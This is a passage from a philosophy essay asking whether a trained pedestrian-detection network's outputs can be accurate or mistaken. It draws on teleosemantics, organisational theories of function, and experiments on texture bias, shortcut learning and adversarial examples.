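Adams and Maher (2017), in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use Haugeland's ideas to argue against Burge's claim that states produced by perceptual constancies have accuracy conditions. Shivering has the function of indicating that a mammal's core temperature has dropped too low, but a mammal can shiver when its temperature hasn't dropped. A state can therefore indicate something wrongly without any constancy, and Burge doesn't count such states as representations. A constancy mechanism differs in that it responds to something outside the body despite changes in sensory input. Adams and Maher see no reason why that difference should matter. They argue that the image on the retina is as real as the table that causes it, so a mechanism that separates the two hasn't thereby separated appearance from reality.

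They also doubt that variation in the input matters. A sphere, unlike a cube, has the same outline from every direction, but it would be odd to conclude that we can represent cubes but not spheres. They admit that this example isn't decisive, and a defender of Burge could point out that the sphere's image still grows and shrinks with distance.

Adams and Maher also object that a constancy mechanism by itself represents things only derivatively. They call a system originally beholden to a norm if and only if it can modify its own behaviour in response to its failures to meet that norm, though it doesn't have to detect or correct every failure. Any other system under a norm is only derivatively beholden to it. If Nat says that the window should be shut, somebody else has to shut it, whereas if he tells himself to shut his mouth, he can do it himself. Constancy mechanisms often make distant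 things look too small, and they can't adjust themselves in response, though they may be part of a larger system that can correct them.

The detector fails this test when it leaves the factory, because its weights are frozen and only engineers can retrain it. A detector that used radar to correct its own responses would seem to pass, since the definition does not require the corrections to matter to the system that makes them. Adams and Maher's condition is therefore much easier for a machine to meet than Haugeland's, but it makes the accuracy norm depend on whether self-correction is switched on. If the carmaker switched off the radar correction to keep its cars predictable, the detector would lose its accuracy norm, even though it would respond to the next shadow as before.

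Some evidence, which other researchers have questioned, indicates that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for giving alarm calls when there is no predator and reward them for correct calls. If so, Adams and Maher suggest, the monkeys' visual experiences might be originally beholden to accuracy as part of a larger system of social interactions. But engineers also respond to a detector's false reports and change how it behaves, so perhaps the detector and its engineers form such a system too. One difference is that an infant monkey changes its own behaviour when punished, whereas the engineers have to run a training procedure on the detector. Whether that matters depends on whether the training procedure counts as part of the detector, and the definition doesn't specify where a system ends.

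### Norms from self-maintenance

Organisational theories of norms offer a clearer account of what a system might stand to lose. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground norms in how a living thing maintains itself now, not in its evolutionary past. An organism has to keep taking in energy and renewing its parts to survive. Its heart has the function of pumping blood because the rest of the body depends on the pumping for its upkeep, and the heart depends on the rest of the body in turn. The body's needs also determine how fast the heart should beat. The standard by which a heart can fail therefore comes from the organism's own continued existence.

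Barandiaran and Rama mention cars, along with rocks, tables and clouds, as things that don't maintain themselves in this way. The detector needs power from the car and helps it avoid crashes, but the car doesn't produce or renew its own parts, so on this theory a false report violates no norm of the car's own. One could argue that the carmaker maintains itself, since it uses the money from selling cars to pay the people who build more of them. The detector might then be something like an organ of the company. But the standard would belong to the company, so it would still depend on the deployer's aims.

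However, Barandiaran and Rama don't think metabolism is the only source of norms. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but many habits that support one another can form an organisation with its own conditions for survival. An action can then go wrong by threatening that organisation, even if it does the body no harm. They count behaviour as goal-directed only if the system begins an action in relation to the goal, compensates when something interferes, and ends the action in a way that makes sense, for example because it has succeeded.

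A detector with frozen weights has no habits that grow stronger with use. A car that kept learning from its own driving might eventually develop a network of such habits. But Barandiaran and Rama describe the organisation of behaviour as embedded in a living body and contributing to that body, so their theory may not extend to a car.

### Functions without goals

A heart or a kidney has a standard to meet even though nothing matters to it. A kidney that stops filtering blood, for example, has failed to perform its function. Perhaps a detector can also have a function without having a stake in anything.

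An organisational theorist can answer that the stake belongs to the whole person, whose life depends on the kidney. But a donor kidney being carried on ice between hospitals is not keeping anyone alive, and surgeons would still call it defective if it could no longer filter blood. An etiological theory explains this easily, because the kidney's function comes from what kidneys did in the past. An organisational theorist has to appeal to the body the kidney came from or the one it will join.

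A failing kidney isn't inaccurate about anything, so the example does not show that the detector has an accuracy norm. Haugeland could accept the example, since he never denied that things without a stake can malfunction. To answer him, we would also have to show that the detector's function is to represent accurately, which teleosemanticists try to derive from its training. If they succeed, the kidney example gives us a reason not to require that the detector also have a stake.

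Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also uses the heart to distinguish having a standard from being an agent. Unlike a glacier, a heart can do its job well or badly, but it pursues no goals. Butlin attributes functions to features of a system and goals to whole systems. He asks which artificial systems have goals, starting from Dretske's account of recruitment by learning, which Dretske also used to explain what makes behaviour an action.

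Butlin argues that this account counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned from labelled examples to sort images into 1,000 categories. Training recruited its internal states much as it recruited the detector's leg unit. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's criteria for agency, but Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet is an agent, because it has the function of classifying images but doesn't pursue any goal.

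According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to how one output can prepare for another. During training, the feedback specified the correct label for each image, and the network's answers did not affect which image came next. By contrast, a system trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward, and its action partly determines the situation it faces next. It therefore has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

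Butlin illustrates this with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts its estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

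Suppose a driving system loses 1 point for slowing down before a crossing and then gains 10 points for stopping in time. Let *γ* be 0.9, start both estimates at 0, and change each estimate by half of its error. After the first run, the estimate for slowing down is −0.5 and the estimate for stopping is 5. If the system slows down again, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 4, so the estimate for slowing down rises to 1.5. That estimate is now positive, even though the system lost a point each time it slowed down.

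Butlin counts DQN as an agent because it learns to select outputs for their consequences. Its agency depends on how it learned, so DQN would still be an agent if engineers froze its weights, but a second network trained on labelled examples to copy its every move would not.

Like AlexNet, a supervised pedestrian detector can have a function, in its case marking people, without having any goal that the function serves. Its lack of goals therefore doesn't prove that it has no accuracy standard. Having a goal in Butlin's sense also doesn't make success matter to a system. DQN learns to raise its score, but a low score doesn't threaten its existence, and it need not care about losing. A philosopher who thinks a system has a standard only if success matters to it has no more reason to attribute one to DQN than to AlexNet.

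Suppose engineers freeze the detector and build it into a car whose planner learns by reinforcement. The car as a whole can then acquire a goal, and the detector's false reports can interfere with that goal. But the detector's weights stay the same, and so does any function it got from the annotators' labels. The planner learns how best to use the reports it receives, and might learn to ignore some of them on country roads at dusk.

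If the engineers also let the rewards change the detector's weights, the detector may acquire a new function, but the goal still belongs to the car. On an organisational theory, nothing is at stake even for the car, because learning to drive well doesn't make it maintain itself.

### Perception without correctness

Dilworth (2006), in *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception*, begins with what sense organs did for animals as they evolved. An animal without senses can respond to a predator only once the predator is attacking it, whereas an animal that can see or hear the predator coming has time to run. Dilworth concludes that perception is a whole interaction between an animal and something in its surroundings, and that sensory input is only the beginning of that interaction.

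He calls his theory reflexive because the perceiver's response is directed back at its cause. A system *Z* perceives *X* just in case *X* causes a sense organ or sensor of *Z* to give *Z* a disposition toward *X*. The system need not act on the disposition straight away. A predator that sees its prey on the horizon becomes disposed to eat it when it gets close enough, and a paralysed person can acquire dispositions she cannot act on.

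Machines can perceive in this sense. An art gallery's alarm that detects an intruder and traps him behind steel shutters perceives him. A passive security camera that records him for someone to watch later doesn't perceive him, because it acquires no disposition toward him. The person who watches the recording perceives him with the camera's help.

The theory sometimes counts an unexpected system as the perceiver. If a robotic car senses that its oil is low and drives to a garage to refill itself, the car perceives the low oil. If the garage's equipment reads the same sensor and adds the oil, the equipment is the perceiver. Similarly, a pedestrian detector in a car contributes to perception when its output makes the car ready to brake, but not when it only stores its results for a traffic survey.

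Dilworth says that machine perception need not be correct, or even process information. He reasons that sense organs helped animals by widening the range of ways they could interact with their surroundings, which doesn't require any particular episode of perception to be correct. For Burge, an inaccurate perception is like a shot that misses its target, but Dilworth's definition doesn't mention a target. When the car braked at dusk, the shadow caused it to brake, so by Dilworth's definition the car perceived the shadow, and nothing in the definition implies that it mistook the shadow for a person.

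Yet Dilworth also thinks that genuine machine perception must allow for misperception. In one of his examples, the gallery's alarm becomes so sensitive that it closes the shutters in response to a fly. In another, a furnace's program, which should turn on the heat at 70 degrees, does so only at 65. The sensors may be working as before, so he argues that the difference between correct and incorrect perception depends mainly on what the system does with their signals.

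The fly example is hard to reconcile with his definition. The fly caused the alarm to trap the fly, so by that definition the alarm perceived the fly. To say that it misperceived the fly as an intruder, we need a reason why it should trap only intruders. Dilworth can't appeal to an evolved function, because he holds that machines have no evolutionary history and so no such functions. In both examples the machine has stopped doing what its makers set it up to do, which suggests that the standard comes from them. The pedestrian detector, however, would have responded to the shadow in the same way when it left the factory, so we can't use its earlier behaviour to show that its report was a misperception.

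The claim that machines lack functions is also harder to defend for a trained detector than for a furnace. Dilworth considers only evolutionary history, and his examples are devices that do what their builders designed them to do. A teleosemanticist could accept his account of what it takes to perceive something and use the detector's training to explain when its perceptions are correct.

Dilworth doesn't rule this out. He proposes the reflexive theory only for simple machines, and he allows that people may also have a second, informational kind of perception, in which they receive information about the world and then decide what to do. He doesn't argue that any machine has this second kind. Whether a trained detector could have it depends on what its internal states carry information about, and on whether training gave them the function of carrying that information.

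## What trained vision modules turn out to track

If teleosemanticists are right, a detector's states have the function of carrying whatever information explains why training kept them. But several things usually appeared together in the training photographs, and the output "person" carried information about all of them. Experimenters test which of them a network responds to by making images that contain some without the others.

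### Three things "person" could mean

The output could mean that a person is there, that an annotator would label a person there, or that a proxy is present. A proxy is a feature that happened to accompany people in the training photographs, such as an upright dark shape of human proportions. Since the loss depends only on how well the score matches the label, a low loss is compatible with all three meanings.

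Each candidate implies a different list of errors:

| Scene and output | Object | Label | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow at dusk; "person" | error | error | correct |
| A shop-window mannequin of a kind that annotators regularly mark; "person" | error | correct | correct |
| A child crouching in a yellow raincoat; "no person" | error | error | correct |
| A distant man in black, too small for annotators to bother with; "no person" | error | correct | error |

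The detector is wrong all four times if its output is about people, twice if it is about labels, and once if it is about dark shapes.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known experiment of this kind tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The test used 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, made by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure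 was 22.1 per cent, and for three other networks it ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

All four networks had correctly classified the original pictures of objects and textures, so they could use either cue when the two did not conflict. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks had never needed to learn overall shape to classify ImageNet pictures. A network limited to patches of nine by nine pixels still included the right label in its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

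They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network scored only 10 per cent when trained and tested on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them, with the same architecture and categories as before, classified the conflicting images by shape in 81 per cent of its decisions. What a network responds to therefore depends heavily on which features accompany the labels in its training data.

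It is less clear that "elephant" is a false label for the repainted cat. The experimenters told their human participants, "There is no right or wrong answer". No animal has ever looked like that. One could say that the picture shows a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and that the network identified the skin.

That reply is harder to make about a medical example. Researchers call a feature a "shortcut" if it predicts the label in the usual test data but fails elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other. Networks could identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861 for detecting pneumonia, on a scale where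 guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

Suppose such a network reports pneumonia in a healthy patient because the X-ray looks like those from the first hospital. The output is correct if we read it as a report of where the X-ray was taken, and reports of that kind lowered the loss in training. Any doctor would call it a wrong diagnosis, but she would be judging it by the hospital's purpose, so her verdict doesn't show that training made the network's internal state represent pneumonia.

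### Was it really texture?

Later researchers have disputed what the repainted cats showed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave the networks more texture to use, and that the texture still contained fragments of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

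Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut photographs into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid destroys an object's overall shape, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up the shapes of its parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people and a dozen networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

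| | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training depended mostly on the shapes of small parts, and newer training methods greatly reduced this dependence. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to the human results.

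CLIP mostly gave the right answer whichever cue the experimenters removed, whereas a state that represented only one proxy should fail when that proxy disappears. The remaining cues had little in common except that they came from the same kind of object, which is also why annotators and caption writers used the same word. On Shea's theory, this robustness would favour the view that the state represents the object. One can still insist that it represents "this outline or that texture or that colour", but that is the disjunction problem again. The evidence is weaker because Burgert and colleagues tested easy cases, mainly photographs that a ResNet-50 had already classified with great confidence.

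A second group of critics focused on how to score the original test. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the conflicting texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores as much as training on repainted images did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in such images. Their agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't tell that a texture is meant to come from a clock, a network's failure to report a clock reveals little about whether it favors shape or texture.

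Kim and colleagues also object to expressing the result as a ratio, because a network that gets the shape right in 8 per cent of images and the texture right in 2 per cent has the same shape score as one that manages 80 and 20 per cent. They propose measuring sensitivity to each cue separately, by where the network ranks the correct label among all possible labels. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, and the average over all images is the sensitivity. They tested this measure on 6,000 new images, each showing either a shape or a texture by itself. ResNet-50's preference for texture, which had been 0.77 on the old images, was 0.49 on the new ones, almost exactly neutral. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

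The new test is also limited, because its shapes come from categories such as clocks and its textures from categories such as strawberries, so a network never has to choose between two cues for the same thing. It measures which cues a network can use, whereas the older test was meant to measure which cues a network relies on when they disagree, as they do when a shadow has a person's outline but no clothes or skin.

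In two larger families of networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested. DINOv2 is especially relevant to the choice between object and label, because its developers trained it on images without labels. Kim and colleagues added only a final layer that learned from ImageNet's labels, so the rest of the network didn't get its sensitivity to shape from the annotators' judgements.

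The order in which a network receives visual input can matter too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks relied more on shape when their training images were adjusted to imitate how a child's eyesight matures. The study used the old ratio to measure this, so Kim's criticisms apply. But if the result holds, two networks can learn from the same photographs and labels but use different features.

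Whether a feature such as texture is a shortcut or a good way of recognising something depends on the thing being recognised. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images rely heavily on texture, and that several medical networks rely on colour. A ploughed field seen from above looks the way it does largely because of its texture, and a pathologist looks at the colour of a stained tissue sample.

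### When the annotators are wrong

Mislabelled items make it possible to distinguish tracking the object from tracking the label. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels by finding items where a trained network confidently disagreed with the label, then asking people to judge them. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set.

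Occasional labeling mistakes can't show whether a network tracks objects or labels. When a network correctly names the object in a mislabeled image, the benchmark counts the answer as an error. This could mean that the network tracks the object rather than the label, but it could also mean that the network predicts what annotators would usually write, and an annotator slipped this time.

Systematic labelling mistakes can help show whether a network tracks the labels or what is in the picture, and in some networks the evidence favours the labels. The small ResNet-18 did better than the larger ResNet-50, which normally beats it, on the ImageNet images whose labels Northcutt and colleagues had corrected. They suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels. If so, greater capacity can make a network match the annotators' labels more closely and the contents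 of the picture less closely.

### Patterns that nobody can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. In a famous case, a network that had classified an image correctly as a panda classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such answers are responses to real patterns. Researchers had long regarded them as flukes caused by noise in the training data.

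They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. Let *y* be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *f*(*x*) be the feature's value for the image *x*. The feature is *ρ*-useful, for some positive *ρ*, if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is at least *ρ*. A feature that takes the value 1 or −1 and matches the label in nine images out of ten has an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. To find out whether the feature is robust, we let an adversary change each image by a small permitted amount *δ* and average the worst values of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*). If an invisible change can always flip the feature to the wrong value, this average is −1, and the feature is useful but not robust.

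To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered every picture in a training set until an ordinary network misclassified it, then replaced its label with the network's wrong answer. In one version they chose a single wrong label for each class, so every picture of a dog might be labelled "frog". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

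A network that had learned from the visible dogs would have called every dog in the test a frog and scored close to zero. The new network got 43.7 per cent right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would get 10 per cent. It got 63.3 per cent when the experimenters picked the wrong labels at random, and 95.3 per cent when it was trained normally. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the three figures were 64.4, 87.9 and 96.6 per cent.

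The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about the animals in ordinary pictures. Suppose a pedestrian detector relies partly on such a pattern, and it outputs "person" when somebody puts a sticker of the pattern on a lamp post. The output is correct if it means that the pattern is present, but wrong if it means that a person is present. In the second case, the error was caused by a pattern that had usually led the detector to correct answers.

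Not every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness in one particular network. They test the altered image on four other networks, trained the same way but from different random starting weights. If these networks also change their classifications, the attacker has probably altered a pattern that all of them learned from the data. If they don't, the weakness is probably specific to the network under attack.

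The two kinds also behave differently when experimenters slightly flip, crop, rotate or recolour the image. Ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's chosen label 95.1 per cent of the time. Images designed to fool only one network kept it 3.9 per cent of the time, and the network returned to the right answer in 85.7 per cent of cases. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum. Weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploit patterns in the data. Training a network on such attacks, known as adversarial training, protects it well against bugs, and attackers then need much larger changes to alter the patterns it uses.

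Bugs matter here because they cause errors even on the proxy interpretation. When a bug makes a network output "frog", the image contains no frog, no annotator would label it "frog", and it hasn't gained a pattern that correlated with frogs in training.

### Signal, noise or artefact

A pattern can help a network predict labels without being a feature of the things in the picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that debates about adversarial examples have recognised only signal and noise, and have overlooked artefacts, which the method of processing introduces. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, can help us work out where the sun was, but the flare was not in the scene, and its shape depends as much on the lens as on the sun.

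His most instructive example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers can approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another by adding up smooth waves. Near the jump, the sum overshoots the level it should reach. Adding more waves squeezes this overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. Someone can correctly read the overshoot as a sign of where the jump is, but would be wrong to read it as the height of the signal. Similarly, a pattern that a network detects but people can't see might be a good sign that a dog is present and still be wrong as a description of what the dog looks like.

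Buckner doesn't dismiss everything people can't see. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to us may look vivid to them. He also argues that what counts as an artefact depends on our purposes. The film director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they weren't artefacts. He adds that because adversarial images are usually artificial, there is often no fact about what they really show. This point applies better to the cat with elephant skin than to a sticker on a lamp post, because we can walk over to the lamp post and check that nobody is there.

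Among other things, Buckner proposes studying the same data by very different methods, since a pattern that shows up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. The four extra networks that Crawford and colleagues used are a weak version of this test, because networks with the same architecture and training could share an artefact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closer to it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested the invisible patterns on networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and found the patterns of little use there. They conclude that the patterns are more like shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

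This counts against treating the patterns as part of what dogs look like, but they can still carry information about dogs. A network trained only on such patterns could name ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance. Similarly, a bat's echoes carry information about moths even though most other animals can't use them.

Buckner's other test is intervention. If we could change the dog by changing the pattern, the pattern would probably be real. For a pedestrian detector, the useful experiment is to change the scene and observe the output. We can have someone walk in and out of view against a fixed background, then change the background while the person stands still. If the output follows the person, the background wasn't the cue. But the experiment doesn't show whether the detector is responding to the person or the person's outline, since the two appear and disappear together.

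### Do networks have perceptual constancy?

Burge would look for perceptual constancy. A stable output in the tests with flipped and recoloured images is not enough to show it, because the ordinary adversarial images kept their false labels through the same changes. A detector that labelled everything "person" would be perfectly stable too. A system with size constancy must also tell a distant adult from a nearby toddler.

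Alban Flachot and colleagues tested colour constancy in this stricter sense in 2022. They made artificial three-dimensional scenes containing objects with 1,600 different surface colours, lit them with 278 kinds of natural light, and trained networks to name the surface. The networks did well when tested under new lights, even though one surface can reflect very different light to the simulated eye under two lights, and different surfaces can reflect similar light. They did better when the new light resembled a variety of daylight, and worse as the experimenters removed clues from the scene. People's colour constancy also gets worse with fewer clues.

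The experimenters gave these networks the right answers during training, so their constancy may only reflect what they were trained to do. In a 2021 study of gloss, Katherine Storrs and colleagues instead trained networks to model images of bumpy surfaces, some shiny and some matt, without any information about material, shape or lighting. The networks' internal states still came to group the images by material and by lighting. Gloss values that the researchers read off from those states predicted people's judgements better than the real gloss did, including which matt surfaces people would mistake for shiny ones.

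*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes SciNet, a network that had to compress a record of a pendulum's past positions into three numbers and use them to predict its later positions. One number came to match the strength of the damping and another the constant that governs how the pendulum swings back, while the third hardly varied. Both properties stay the same as the pendulum moves, and the network was not given information about either.

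These systems meet the part of Burge's criterion that an experiment can check. Their states change when the feature changes, but not when only the input does. We also explain their failures by comparing an estimate with the real surface, which Burge thinks is distinctive of vision science. For example, we can't explain the gloss network's error without mentioning that the surface was matt.

Burge wouldn't call a constancy perceptual unless it also involved representation, but a teleosemanticist who accepts a neutral description of constancy can say that the colour network meets it. The gloss result leaves another doubt, because the researchers, not the network, extracted the verdict about gloss from the network's states. As Baker and colleagues stress, a system's state can carry easily read information that nothing in the system uses. The colour network did use its information, since its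 own output named the surface. But none of these networks is the kind of whole individual that Burge thinks does the perceiving.

### Error, correct report or neither

Discovering which cue a network uses doesn't by itself show that its state is about the cue. A birdwatcher may recognise hawks entirely by their outline. If a toy kite fools her, she is mistaken, even though she saw the outline correctly, because her judgment was about a hawk. Those who say that the detector was wrong about a person can likewise treat its sensitivity to dark shapes as its means of detecting people.

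The birdwatcher, however, can look again through binoculars, and she would take back her claim if she saw the string. The evidence for interpreting a network this way is strongest when the network has several independent ways of reaching the same answer, as CLIP does, and weakest when it depends on only one, as the pneumonia network partly depended on the look of a hospital's X-rays.

We may be more inclined to say that a network's state correctly represents a cue when the network relies almost entirely on that cue, as Neander says of the frog. Some evidence suggests that people find the networks' answers natural when they are understood this way. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people strange adversarial images and asked which labels a computer would give them. People guessed right well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks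 capture what things look like but can't distinguish this from what they are. On that view, the detector at dusk correctly detected something that looked like a person.

But the proxy is often hard to specify. After years of experiments, researchers still disagree about whether ResNet-50 responds to textures or to the shapes of small parts. They may eventually settle this, but the interpretation requires a definite answer about what the network's content is. Defining that content as "whatever activates the network" would make every output correct, including those caused by bugs.

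Boge rejects both interpretations. He argues that a network's states are functional concept proxies, not representations with content. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others, which is a different sense of "proxy" from a feature that accompanies people. He bases his argument partly on an experiment by David Bau and colleagues with a network that generated pictures. When they switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures, just as a person who lost the concept of a tree might stop drawing them. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Nobody with a concept of a bed connects it with such smudges, so Boge concludes that the network had only learned which pixels go together.

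Boge interprets adversarial examples similarly. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because of a trace of make-up, we would wonder whether something was wrong with the officer rather than credit the officer with a strange alternative concept of the man. In his view, the only condition a network's patterns have to satisfy is that training ends near a minimum of the loss.

The smudges are good evidence that the network lacked the concept of a bed, since Boge thinks a concept has to connect with other meaningful concepts and grow as one learns more. They are weaker evidence that it lacked perceptual content, since Burge thinks spiders can misjudge a distance even though they have no concepts. Boge's remark about the loss also seems to prove too much. One could say the same of a frog, whose visual states only had to let enough frogs survive to breed. Teleosemanticists use survival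 to explain how those states got their content, but they don't treat it as the content itself.

The remaining possibility is that the states have content but nothing fixes exactly what it is. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in the brain, where some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If representing is only carrying information, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture all at once, and recording more responses doesn't narrow this down. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a unit which responds to horses, and to cows at night, may seem to have two meanings when it has one and sometimes makes mistakes. It recommends looking at what training optimised the unit for, but tracking people, labels and dark shapes all helped to lower the loss. *The Representational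 Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) warns against even assuming that individual units stand for individual features of the world.

A detector can make errors even if its content is indeterminate. If its output could be about the object, the label or the proxy, an output that is false on all three readings is still an error. For example, a bug might make the detector report a person in a patch of empty sky. The report of the shadow at dusk is different, because it was false about people and labels but true about upright dark shapes. There may be no fact about whether that report was wrong unless something besides training narrows down the content, such as how the brakes use the output or what the carmaker specified.

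## How a system's own function is told apart from its users' aims

If the report of a shadow was false only because of what the carmaker specified, the detector failed to meet the carmaker's standard and perhaps none of its own. Teleosemanticists need to distinguish these two kinds of standard even when they are not discussing machines, because they use functions to explain how a thought can be about something. An intention is already about something, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the explanation would be circular if those functions depended on anyone's intentions.

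### Symbols, gauges and natural systems

Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, applied the term "representational system" to anything whose job is to indicate the condition of something else. His examples included a car's tachometer, a doorbell and a nerve cell that responds to edges, and he didn't ask where each of them got its job. In his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he used that question to distinguish three types of system, which *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises:

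- Type I systems consist of symbols, which have no power of their own to indicate anything. Maps and codes belong here. A coach who explains a basketball play with coins and popcorn can let any coin stand for any player.
- Type II systems, such as gauges, consist of signs that depend causally on what they indicate, but people give them their job.
- Type III systems, which Dretske also called natural, consist of signs that have the job of indicating something although nobody gave it to them.

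A fuel gauge shows how much people contribute to a Type II system. The needle follows a float, so it indicates the fuel's level and usually also its weight. Suppose a mechanic repaints the dial in kilograms, and somebody then fills the tank with a lighter fuel. The needle points where it always did for a full tank, but the reading is now too high. People can change what counts as an error by changing what they use the gauge for, but only within limits, since no new dial would make it a gauge of tyre pressure.

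In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske called a function conventional if it comes from the purposes of designers, builders or users, and natural if it comes from evolution or learning. The pedestrian detector is hard to classify. Before training, engineers had decided that a high number would stand for a person, but the number still depended on arbitrary weights, so the output was like one of the coach's coins. After training, the number did depend on whether people were present, so it was more like a gauge. But nobody assigned a function to the unit that responds to leg-like shapes. It came to control the score because of what it indicates, which is how Dretske thought learning gives an animal's internal states their functions.

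Dretske might not have called the leg unit natural. According to Butlin, Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed how artificial neural networks learn in *Explaining Behavior*. A trained detector seems to be both artificial and learned, because engineers designed its chip and training procedure, but feedback produced its weights.

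Dretske also thought that only learning can make an animal's thoughts control its behaviour, and Dennett asked why evolution or design couldn't do the same. Butlin's partial answer appeals to autonomy, meaning how far a system is independent of what its designers knew. A thermostat has almost none, because its maker knew how the metal strip bends with temperature and put it there for that reason. The leg unit has more, since the engineers may not have known that such a unit would help. But autonomy comes in degrees, so it can't sharply separate natural from conventional functions.

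### Chameleons and screwdrivers

Millikan's theory allows one thing to have functions from both sources. A mechanism's direct proper function is the effect that explains why mechanisms of its kind have continued to be reproduced. In her example, the direct proper function of a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism is to hide the animal from predators. Suppose a chameleon climbs onto a branch with a pattern of browns that none of its ancestors ever met. The mechanism now has the derived proper function of giving the animal's skin that pattern. If the skin turns bright green, something has gone wrong, even though the pattern is new.

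A screwdriver has the direct proper function of turning screws, because that is why people keep making screwdrivers. When you use one to drive a screw into a shelf, your intention gives it the derived function of driving that screw. If you use it to open a tin of paint, you give it a different derived function, but its direct function is still to turn screws.

This distinction helps with the detector that learned from its annotators to mark mannequins. We can say that its direct function, from training, is to mark people and mannequins, while its derived function, from the engineers' intentions, is to mark only people. When the detector marks a mannequin, it performs its direct function but fails to perform its derived one.

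But a defender of the deployment view could use the chameleon to argue that the leg unit's function comes from people too. Sam's colour-changing mechanism produces the brown pattern, whose function goes back to natural selection. Similarly, the training procedure produced the leg unit, whose function would go back to the engineers who designed that procedure to produce networks with a low loss.

### Five cases

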